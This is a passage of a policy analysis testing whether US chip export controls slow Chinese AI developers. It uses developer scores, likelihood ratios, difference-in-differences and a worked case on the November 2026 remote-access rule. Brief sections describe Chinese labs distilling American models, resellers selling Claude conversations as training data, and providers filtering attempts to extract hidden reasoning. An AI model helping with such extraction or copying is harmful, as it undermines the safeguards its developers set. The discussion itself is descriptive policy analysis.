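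### The number of developers near the frontier

Epoch AI scored the best models of nine large developers as follows in its data to June 2026.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 |
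| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 |

If "near" means within 10 points, three Chinese developers qualify. This counts somewhat against the follower reading, because a national chip shortage should leave enough chips for only one or two serious contenders, as Lennart Heim expected. The ordinary-follower claim fits slightly better, because several companies can each raise a modest amount of money without hindering one another, whereas chips come from a shared pool and one laboratory's purchases leave fewer for the rest.

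The result depends on the threshold. Within 7 points, about half a year of frontier progress, there are four American developers and no Chinese ones. With that threshold, the same data would support the follower reading, although the count would then mostly measure the lag again. Anyone using this test should fix the threshold beforehand and watch how the count changes. With a threshold of 10 points, three of the four Chinese companies were inside it in both December 2025 and June 2026, though Z.ai had replaced DeepSeek among the three.

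The main confounder is that Chinese laboratories publish their methods and parameters and adopt one another's ideas. Three strong laboratories may owe their position to one discovery, which required compute for only one set of experiments. A lack of chips also can't explain xAI's place at the bottom, because it trained the two largest models in the compute table and still trails four Chinese companies.

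### Rationing and pricing of services

A company short of chips can still train one good model, but it will struggle to run that model for everyone who wants it. After launching K3, Moonshot paused new Kimi subscriptions because it lacked compute, according to the newsletter post *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek had also restricted access after R1. Under the follower reading, such episodes have a probability of 0.8.

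They are fairly likely under the other claims too, because any company can underestimate demand. American companies were also rationing, and The Decoder reported in its coverage of DeepSeek V4 that demand from AI agents was pushing DeepSeek's rivals to raise prices and limit usage, so worldwide demand is the main confounder. Moonshot also paused subscriptions before it released K3's parameters, when nobody else could run the model and all the demand fell on its own chips.

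How long a shortage lasts would be better evidence than whether one occurs. A company that can rent chips freely should recover within weeks once customers are paying, even if it started with little money. If Chinese companies stay closed to new customers for many months while American ones with similar growth reopen, the ratio against the ordinary-follower claim might be 2 or 3 rather than 1.3.

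Prices are harder to interpret. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, GLM-5.2 $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 $0.87, while Anthropic's Fable costs $50, according to Fortune. If a chip shortage dominated pricing, Chinese companies should charge more than American ones for similar work, or at least similar prices to one another. But K3 costs 17 times as much as V4. Model size, efficiency and commercial strategy probably explain most of that range, and V4's design needs far less compute for long texts.

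### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have complained openly about their disadvantage. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit at Tsinghua University that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. Moonshot's president told Fortune that the company cannot simply scale up compute.

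These statements are less convincing because the speakers may have something to gain from them. A technical lead who describes a compute gap may be asking his employer for a bigger budget. A company that is raising money, as Moonshot was in 2026, looks more impressive if it matched the Americans with a fraction of their chips. Complaints about shortage might also persuade Washington to relax its rules or Beijing to pay subsidies. But developers also have a reason to play down the shortage, because the Chinese government is promoting domestic chips and a developer who says they aren't good enough risks annoying it.

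Because of these motives, complaints have a probability of 0.6 even under the failure reading, so the ratio is only 1.5. Claims that outsiders can check deserve more weight. Lin's range agrees with Epoch's estimates for 2025, in which GPT-5 and Grok 4 used 16 and 120 times the compute of Kimi K2 Thinking. But he described the size of the gap, not its cause, so his remark doesn't help distinguish the follower reading from the ordinary-follower claim. Liang Wenfeng did address the cause when he said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans, not money. That statement might be twice as probable under the follower reading, but it is evidence only about DeepSeek.

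Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Epoch AI's analysis of 1,604 Chinese job postings found that start-ups rent computing power from domestic cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and increasingly build their own data centres. Moonshot advertised for someone to procure cloud computing. This shows demand for compute but not whether chips are scarce, because a start-up with little money might rent even if chips were plentiful. Reliable rental prices would help more. If Chinese companies paid far above the world price to rent the same Nvidia chip, that would be strong evidence that chips are scarce, and that the start-ups' lack of money isn't the only constraint.

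### Why changes in the rules can separate cause from circumstance

All five observations describe Chinese developers at a single point in time, when they have fewer chips, less money and a later start, so the effects of the three are hard to separate. A new export rule restricts chips from a specific date but doesn't immediately change a developer's funding or founding year. If developers that rely on the affected chips slow down soon afterwards and others don't, money and a late start are poor explanations for the difference.

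The follower reading predicts that such developers slow down after Washington tightens a rule and recover after it relaxes one, allowing some months for training. The failure reading and the ordinary-follower claim both predict no particular change. Suppose the probability of a relative slowdown after a tightening is 0.6 under the follower reading and 0.15, by coincidence, under each of the other two. Observing a slowdown would then favor the follower reading 4 to 1 over either alternative, raising even odds to 80%. None of the five observations in the table favors it that strongly over both.

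Economists call such a change a natural experiment, because something other than the researcher alters conditions for some people and not for others. It works best if the reason for the change has nothing to do with the outcome, which isn't true of some tightenings of the controls. If Washington tightens them after Chinese companies have had an unusually good year, their next year will probably be less good anyway, and the rule will seem to have worked.

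Three episodes come closest.

For the first year of the controls, Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which is nearly as good as the H100. Their compute changed little, so the follower reading predicts little slowdown, and little is visible. The informative change came in October 2023, when the US began requiring a licence for the H800 too. Chinese laboratories turned to the H20, and *Whack-a-Chip* reports that by late 2024 they had trained highly capable models on it.

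DeepSeek's record after the ban fits a company relying on old chips. The Decoder points out that V4 was DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3, and that R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all reused the V3 design. DeepSeek therefore went 16 months without a new architecture. But R1 had shown how much a developer can gain by adding reinforcement learning to an existing model, so DeepSeek might have kept the V3 design even with plenty of H100s.

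The US government froze H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. The reversal is a fairly clean experiment because its cause had little to do with Chinese models. Blablová and Rahman note that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion.

Chinese models kept improving during the freeze. In Epoch AI's late-2025 data, the best Chinese score rose from 139.4 at the end of April to 145.3 in July, then stopped rising. Qwen3-Max in September, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December all scored between 144.6 and 145.3, while the best American score reached 154.0. Progress resumed in 2026, and Qwen3.7-Max reached 153.2 in May on the revised index.

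The stall began a few months after the freeze and ended after the reversal, so a supporter of the controls could attribute both changes to the policy. There are several reasons for doubt. Nobody had specified the delay in advance, and a delay of three to six months can match almost any dip. Each score is also uncertain by about three points, and Epoch's revised data show a rise of 1.7 points between July and December instead of a standstill. Companies mostly valued the H20 for running models, so its absence should have hurt services before training. The lag also fluctuates, so some half-years will look bad without any rule change. A stall like this might have a probability of 0.5 under the follower reading and 0.3 under the others, for a ratio of about 1.7.

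**The H200 licences.** Hardly any H200s arrived in the first half-year after the Bureau relaxed its policy in January 2026, so a test of the change should date it from the deliveries. The licences can't have contributed much to K3, which Moonshot launched in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) mentions smuggled chips and copying from American models as possible sources of K3's strength, and neither depends on the January rule. Nvidia made some licensed sales before it stopped shipping in November 2026. Any effect of those chips should show in models released in 2027 by the companies that received them.

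### A difference-in-differences example

Researchers can measure a rule's effect by comparing the change at affected developers with the change at unaffected ones, a method economists call difference-in-differences. For example, they could record how many months pass between each developer's flagship models before and after a rule tightens.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that depend on restricted chips | 6 months | 12 months | +6 |
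| Other developers | 6 months | 8 months | +2 |

The estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 months. The dependent developers slowed by six months, but the other developers also slowed by two, perhaps because models everywhere had become larger and took longer to train. Those two months are the estimate of how much the dependent developers would have slowed without the rule, so comparing only before and after would attribute too much of the slowdown to the rule.

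The calculation also removes any disadvantage that stays constant. Suppose the usual interval is D at dependent developers and O at others, t is the change that affects everybody, and e is the effect of the rule. The dependent developers go from D to D + t + e, and the others go from O to O + t, so the difference between the two changes is e. If dependent developers are poorer and always take three months longer, those three months are in D both times and cancel. The method can therefore address the ordinary-follower claim, which no comparison at a single date can do.

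The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, an assumption known as parallel trends. If the dependent developers would have slowed by five months anyway and the others by two, the true effect in the example is one month, not four. Nobody can prove the assumption, because nobody can observe what the dependent developers would have done without the rule. The comparison could mislead here in at least four ways, either because the assumption fails or for a related reason.

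- Money may change at the same time. American companies would be a tempting comparison group, but investment in them took off soon after the October 2022 rule. They would have sped up relative to Chinese companies without any controls, and the method would attribute the difference to the rule.
- The rule may affect the comparison group. If Chinese companies that lose access to Nvidia chips start buying Huawei's, the companies that already used Huawei's get fewer. Both groups slow down, and the estimate is too small. Chips that Nvidia can't sell in China also go to American buyers, which would make an estimate based on American companies too large.
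- Companies may act early, as Chinese firms did when they stockpiled memory before the December 2024 rule. The "after" period then begins with full warehouses, and the effect seems smaller or later than it is.
- Some developers may drop out. A company that gives up on flagship models has no interval to record, so the worst-affected developers vanish from the data.

It is also hard to tell which companies belong in which group. Nearly all notable Chinese models up to 2024 used Western chips, and start-ups that own no Nvidia chips may still depend on them through the cloud companies they rent from. The clearest exceptions are Huawei and iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-technology company whose Spark 3.5, in January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Two companies make a poor comparison group, especially since neither is near the frontier.

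The outcome also needs a definition. DeepSeek went 16 months between new architectures but released an improved model every few months in between, so a researcher who counts every release will find no slowdown. A fixed limit on chip performance also becomes stricter as the best chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on the arithmetic most common in AI doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, if a legal chip matches the best one on the day of a rule, the best chip two years later would be 2.6 times as fast, so treating all the time after the rule as a single period can hide a growing effect.

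Researchers can partly test the parallel-trends assumption by checking whether the two groups moved together for several releases before the rule. They can also run the same calculation on a date when no rule changed, which should give an effect near zero. If a tightening lengthened the intervals by four months, a relaxation that actually delivers chips should shorten them.

The small number of developers limits what any of this can show. Suppose there are five in each group, and each recorded interval varies by chance with a standard deviation of three months. The change in a developer's interval from before to after then has a standard deviation of √2 × 3 = 4.2 months. The average of five such changes has a standard error of 1.9 months, and the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 2.7 months. The estimated effect of four months is only 1.5 standard errors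 from zero.

If the errors follow a bell curve, an estimate 1.5 standard errors from zero is at most about 3 times (e^(1.5² / 2)) as probable if the rule has an effect as if it has none. The ratio is that high only if the follower reading predicted beforehand an effect of exactly four months. So even a well-run study of this size would separate the follower reading from the ordinary-follower claim about as well as the lag on expensive tasks separates the follower reading from the failure reading. Studying several rule changes, some tightening and some loosening, could do better if each affected different developers.

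## A worked case: the reported widening of the gap in late 2026

On 9 October 2026 China Daily reported that the American lead had shrunk to about 3%, a record low. On 19 November the United States restricted one of the main ways in which Chinese companies use American chips without importing them. Seven weeks after the China Daily report, Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A widening gap needs the same checks as a narrowing one before it can be credited to the new rule, and this one mostly fails them.

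### The November rule

Until November, a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without much legal trouble. The US Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department now says its older rules already restricted some of these arrangements, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the department's claims about past deployments contestable. Either way, the convergence up to the autumn of 2026 happened while rented compute was largely open to Chinese companies, so it is weak evidence about whether controls that include renting work.

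The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says its new rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will sell Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

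That isn't enough to train a flagship model in a reasonable time. A training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about a year on 750 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Splitting the run between sites doesn't help much, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres linked to work as one.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the Bureau will judge applications case by case. In guidance issued on 1 December, the Bureau gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to Voice of America.

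### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

The main evidence of a slowdown is a Reuters report of 26 November, which The Business Times published under the title *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its anonymous sources described two companies in different situations.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and one source said safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source thought the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

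Moonshot AI wasn't yet behind its usual release schedule. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally come out around January 2027. A source said Moonshot expects the interval between releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and estimated that K4 might come out around the middle of 2027.

Neither company answered Reuters' questions about the delays. In July, Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation, telling a Chinese newspaper that they came from changes to the model's architecture.

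The rule's timing makes it a poor explanation for GLM-5.5's missed release. A model due in November should have finished most of its training before 19 November, and any data centre that already served Z.ai could legally continue until February. The model's size may also have caused the delay, since GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as GLM-5.3 and a company's first training run at a new size can easily overrun. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* described a chip shortage across the Chinese industry in the summer, so the older controls may have contributed too.

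The rule could still have had an effect before the grace period ended. The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries. A data centre owner who reads that past rentals may have been illegal could also drop a Chinese customer well before the deadline. These effects on compute would take months to show up in a model.

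### Four changes in one autumn

The rule was one of four changes that could have widened the measured gap. The others were a revised index, new American models and stronger safeguards against distillation.

The scores Tom's Hardware gave in late November come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced the index with a new version on 27 October. The new version adds two benchmarks, removes three, upgrades three others, and gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. The firm reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had widened from 3 points to 12.

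| | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version of the index | | | 3 |
| New version, 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| New version, late November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The gap grew by 15 points. The revision seems to have added nine and the release of Fable 5.2 seven, while Kimi's one-point gain offset part of that. Both of the larger changes came before the rule took effect. Fable 5.2 already had its 65 points by 13 November, when it topped the ranking in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The rule therefore accounts for roughly none of the increase.

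The revision may still have revealed a real gap. If leaked test questions in training data had helped Chinese models more than American ones, the old version understated the gap, and switching to private tests would correct that. In that case the gap was already wide in the summer, when commentators were calling it nearly closed, and it didn't widen in October.

Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index in October, which keeps the same scale over time. Sebastian Raschka, a language model researcher, used it to measure each open model's lag in days. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his results, but it appears to be only an automated summary of an article on the Japanese site Gigazine. On the day Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's parameters, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. K3 had been 95 days behind at its release.

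By 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. These figures imply that the lag is counted from 1 September and that the parameters came out on 4 November, which agrees with Moonshot's plan to publish them early that month. On a fixed scale, the newest Chinese flagship was therefore about three months behind and had started closer to the frontier than its predecessor.

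The nine-month gap in Tom's Hardware is a projection, not a measurement. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open models were three to six months behind, and says the gap would grow to nine if the safeguards slowed Chinese developers further. It doesn't explain how it arrived at nine. There have been lags that long before. A tracker by yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts DeepSeek V3 at 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and Epoch AI's estimate of the lag reached 14 months earlier that year.

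### How much the distillation safeguards could explain

Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models harder to copy by hiding the models' full reasoning and using automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% fall in the data distillers collect, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning dropped from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

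Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A model's reasoning can be hidden, but the files it edits and the commands it runs usually can't, so developers can still learn from its coding. Reuters' source says Moonshot has also turned to copying models from Google and Meta.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated what distillation is worth. As ChinaTalk summarises it, American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of around 13 months, and distillation wins back about 6.5 of those. Add an observed lag of 6.5 months, and the safeguards would only have to remove 40% of the benefit to produce the reported figure:

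6.5 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 9.1 months

So the lag could reach nine months in 2027 even if the November rule had no effect. This estimate rests on little evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, and it is probably too high if Nathan Lambert is right that copying matters less as labs use more reinforcement learning. But it is precise enough to show that the two causes are hard to tell apart from the size of the gap.

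It also makes credit for the wider gap harder to assign. If distillation had been hiding a lag caused by a chip shortage, stronger safeguards against it would reveal an effect that the older export controls already had. The Institute's calculation isn't evidence for this, because it assumes that the lead comes from compute.

### The same error in reverse

Neither a widening nor a narrowing of the gap shows by itself whether the controls work, because other things can also change the gap. A small calculation with invented probabilities shows how little evidence the reported widening provides.

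Suppose you read only that the gap has widened, and you think there is a 0.7 probability that something other than the controls changed at the same time, such as the index or the list of American models. If so, the gap would widen with probability 0.9 under either reading. Otherwise, it would widen with probability 0.5 under the follower reading and 0.2 under the failure reading.

| | Something else changed | Nothing else changed | Total |
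|---|---|---|---|
| Follower reading | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Failure reading | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.69 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.78 / 0.69 = 1.13 in favour of the follower reading, which moves even odds to 53%. The same calculation for October's record low gave a ratio of 1.1 in favour of the failure reading, so someone who read both headlines should end up almost exactly where they started. Someone who then learned about the revised index and Fable 5.2 would use only the first column, where the ratio is 1.

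The index scores had already moved apart by 13 November, six days before the new rule took effect. Treating both headlines as verdicts on the controls implies that the controls went from failing to working in about five weeks, without the new rule playing a part. Qian describes a similar mismatch over the whole year, with evaluations repeatedly finding Chinese models behind while commentators kept announcing that they were catching up.

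A less prominent report from the same weeks is better evidence. In August Moonshot signed contracts to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for 432 million yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, which cites Bloomberg's reading of documents filed with Beijing regulators. That is 13.5 million yuan per server, roughly 350% above the going American rate.

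A start-up that pays that much is short of chips as well as money. The price might have a probability of 0.6 under the follower reading and 0.15 under the ordinary-follower claim, since a company that merely started late should pay about what everyone else pays. The resulting ratio of 4 is larger than any benchmark result so far has given between the two. But this is only one set of contracts, and the price may include services or a long rental period. The contracts also predate the November rule, so the premium reflects the earlier controls.

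### What each reading predicts for 2027

The rule came after a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a company the US government had reportedly investigated for smuggling chips. Its timing therefore had little to do with Chinese models' scores, which makes it a better natural experiment than a rule that follows a year of strong Chinese scores. The rule also affects some developers more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. That suggests comparing the two pairs using difference-in-differences.

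The pairs also differ in their exposure to the safeguards. Anthropic counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude in September and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. If Alibaba slows down in 2027, either measure could be the cause. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA a way to tell their effects apart. He expects the safeguards to affect post-training first, and therefore the smaller updates between flagships. A loss of rented compute should mainly hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagships.

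| Releases in 2027 | If the compute rule slows developers | If the safeguards slow them | If neither matters much |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagships from Moonshot and Alibaba | Much later than usual | Somewhat late, or weak at coding | Usual intervals |
| New flagships from Z.ai and DeepSeek | Closer to usual | Late for any that relied on copying | Usual intervals |
| Updates to existing models | Usual intervals | Later or weaker | Usual intervals |

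The follower reading predicts the first column. The failure reading and the ordinary-follower claim both predict the last.

The early results for 2027 will be hard to use as evidence about the rule. If K4 came out in January, most of its training would have fallen within the grace period, so it would hardly count against the rule. Z.ai is a flawed comparison because its flagship was already late before the rule, and Reuters' source expects the rule to delay it further, which suggests that Z.ai also depends on rented chips. Z.ai's best-known use of domestic chips was to serve users, which doesn't show that it can train a flagship on them. Z.ai says that more than 100,000 domestic chips run GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*.

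Flagships whose training starts after 17 February are the best test, and most of them should appear in the second half of 2027. The time between flagships might then grow by at least four months more at Moonshot and Alibaba than at Z.ai and DeepSeek, while all four companies keep up their smaller updates. The probability of that might be 0.3 under the follower reading and 0.08 under each of the others, which would favour the follower reading by almost 4 to 1. If the four companies instead keep to their usual intervals and stay about seven months behind, the probability might be 0.45 under the failure reading and 0.15 under the follower reading, which would favour the failure reading by 3 to 1.

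Either result would count as evidence only if the rule cut the supply of compute. The Bureau could license Moonshot's suppliers, in which case the follower reading predicts no slowdown. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule applies but may be harder to enforce. And ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, which could replace some of what Alibaba loses abroad. Anyone using the 2027 releases as evidence should check the licences and deliveries before the scores.

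The claim that controls backfire will take longer to test. Chan expects the gap to widen at first, but thinks that the move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable over time. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Those chipmakers are far behind. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chip does 25 times as many low-precision operations a second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If a Chinese flagship model were trained entirely on domestic chips and were no further behind than today's, that would be strong evidence against the follower reading, provided that someone other than its developer could confirm which chips were used.
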